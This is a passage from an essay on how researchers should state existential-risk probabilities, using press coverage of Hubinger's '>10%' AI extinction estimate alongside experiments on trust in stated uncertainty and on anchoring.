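Suppose Hubinger had taken Gold's advice and written only that AI might kill everyone and that he was worried. Some readers would have guessed that he meant one chance in a thousand, and others one in two. He could have corrected both guesses by giving his own estimate.

Coxon accused senior people of something close to this, writing that many executives and researchers phrase their concerns to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the public had been hearing a milder view than these people held. When many other employees voiced agreement, Zeteo's writers asked why they had taken so long. People who discover that experts have been holding back may also trust the experts' next reassurance less.

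A commenter on the draft of Carlsmith's report had made the general case five years earlier. People who study existential risk have social reasons to avoid sounding alarmist. Each decision to stay quiet about a high number can seem reasonable, but together they distort everyone's view of what the group believes. The commenter compared this to experts playing down their worries in the early days of COVID-19. Carlsmith agreed that low-balling was a danger but thought that exaggerating for the sake of caution was too. He said his report aimed to give the level of risk he believed in, rather than the level it would be prudent to plan for.

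This reply applies only to people who have an estimate. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in response to Hubinger that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Pressing him for a percentage would have produced an unsupported number.

The reply also doesn't answer part of Gold's objection. Even if Hubinger is sincere, readers could still overrate his figure because of his job. A few words about its basis, such as "this is a judgement, and no model produced it", would have prevented much of this without hiding what he thought.

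### What "more than 10%" leaves out

The same commenter had warned that readers anchor on a lower bound. Maxwell and Chen did this almost at once, changing Hubinger's "more than 10%" to 10% in their headlines. The Irish Times ended its column by joking that the odds of humans still existing by 2030 are "almost 90 per cent". But a risk of more than 10% implies only that the chance of survival is below 90%. If Hubinger's best guess were 40%, the chance of survival would be 60%.

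Even people who dislike bounds find them hard to give up. In the same comment, the critic recalled estimating in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%, which is a bound within a bound. A second researcher doubted the estimate and offered to bet, but the two would first have had to agree on who counted as a safety researcher.

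A bound is enough when it settles which side of a threshold the risk is on. Hubinger's bound would be enough for a government that would fund more safety research at any risk above 1%, but not for one that would halt AI development only if the risk were above 30%.

A bound can also hide a change of mind. Someone whose estimate fell from 60% to 15% could publish ">10%" before and after, and nobody would learn that they had become much less worried. Bounds from different people are just as hard to compare, and averaging them would be meaningless. Shendruk's table gives ">0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and ">95%" for Yudkowsky. The first rules out almost nothing, because nearly anyone who thinks about the question would accept it.

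A cautious author can publish both a best guess and a lower bound, for example "about 20%, and I would be surprised to end up below 10%". Readers then know which figure to use and how firm the lower bound is.

### Experiments on trust and anchoring

Authors may leave out their uncertainty for fear that readers will trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with a total of 5,780 people. Participants read factual claims on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw a number with a range, and others were told in words that the number was uncertain. One experiment took place on the BBC News website, with its readers.

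In the experiments, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from uncertainty expressed in words. A numerical range had little effect on trust, which is encouraging for an author who wants to print one beside an estimate. However, the experiments mostly used measured statistics, and readers might reasonably have less trust in a range around one person's judgement about extinction.

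Experiments on anchoring give more cause for concern. In the best-known one, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated other anchoring questions with 36 groups and again found large effects.

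Everyone in the original experiment could see that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, but a figure from the head of a safety team looks much more relevant, so readers have a better reason to stay near it. The format may also matter. The volunteers compared the answer with a number before estimating it. By writing ">10%", Hubinger has already made the comparison for his readers and left them to choose the estimate. They will probably start at 10% and not move far enough from it.

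Anchoring can also raise people's estimates. A reader who would have said one in a million may settle on 2% after seeing Hubinger's post, without having heard any argument. Some critics fear that such numbers spread alarm, and others fear that they understate the danger. Both could be right, about different readers. None of these experiments used estimates of existential risk, so the size of either effect is unknown.

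### Writing a number that people can quote

In September, reporters mostly kept Hubinger's vivid wording and lost what he had conveyed through a symbol, a pronoun or a second post. Their coverage nearly always included "kill all humans" but often omitted the ">" sign and "I personally." His statement that current models pose little risk was in a follow-up post, so anyone who copied only the first post omitted it. An author should assume that people will quote one sentence without seeing the next.

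The outcome and the deadline therefore belong in the same sentence as the number. The deadline should be a date, such as "before September 2036", because "within the next decade" is easy to confuse with "by the end of the decade", especially when the post above it uses the second phrase. An employee can add "my own estimate, not my employer's" to the sentence that gives the number.

For the invented pandemic estimate, now at 1.2%, a version for quotation might be:

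> I think there is about a 1% chance (my range is 0.5% to 3%) that an engineered pandemic will kill everyone or permanently end civilisation before 2100, if governments keep spending on prevention at today's level.

The full estimate fits in a single post on X, with room for a link to the model. A headline writer will probably cut it to "1% chance that a pandemic ends civilisation before 2100", which keeps the outcome and the deadline but drops the range and the assumption about spending. Printing a range also lets someone who wants a more alarming headline write "up to 3%". Putting the best guess first makes that a little less likely.

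The link cannot stop people from misquoting the number, but it lets others catch the mistake, as a critic did with the comparison between extinction and car crashes. It should lead to the dated version the author is quoting, so that a later revision doesn't make a journalist's accurate quote look like an error.

Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) quotes Hubinger's post almost word for word but describes him as a former Anthropic researcher, although he still worked there. More careful wording by Hubinger would not have prevented that error, but it would have made it harder to move his deadline forward by about six years. A stated best guess would also have given headline writers something better than 10% to print.
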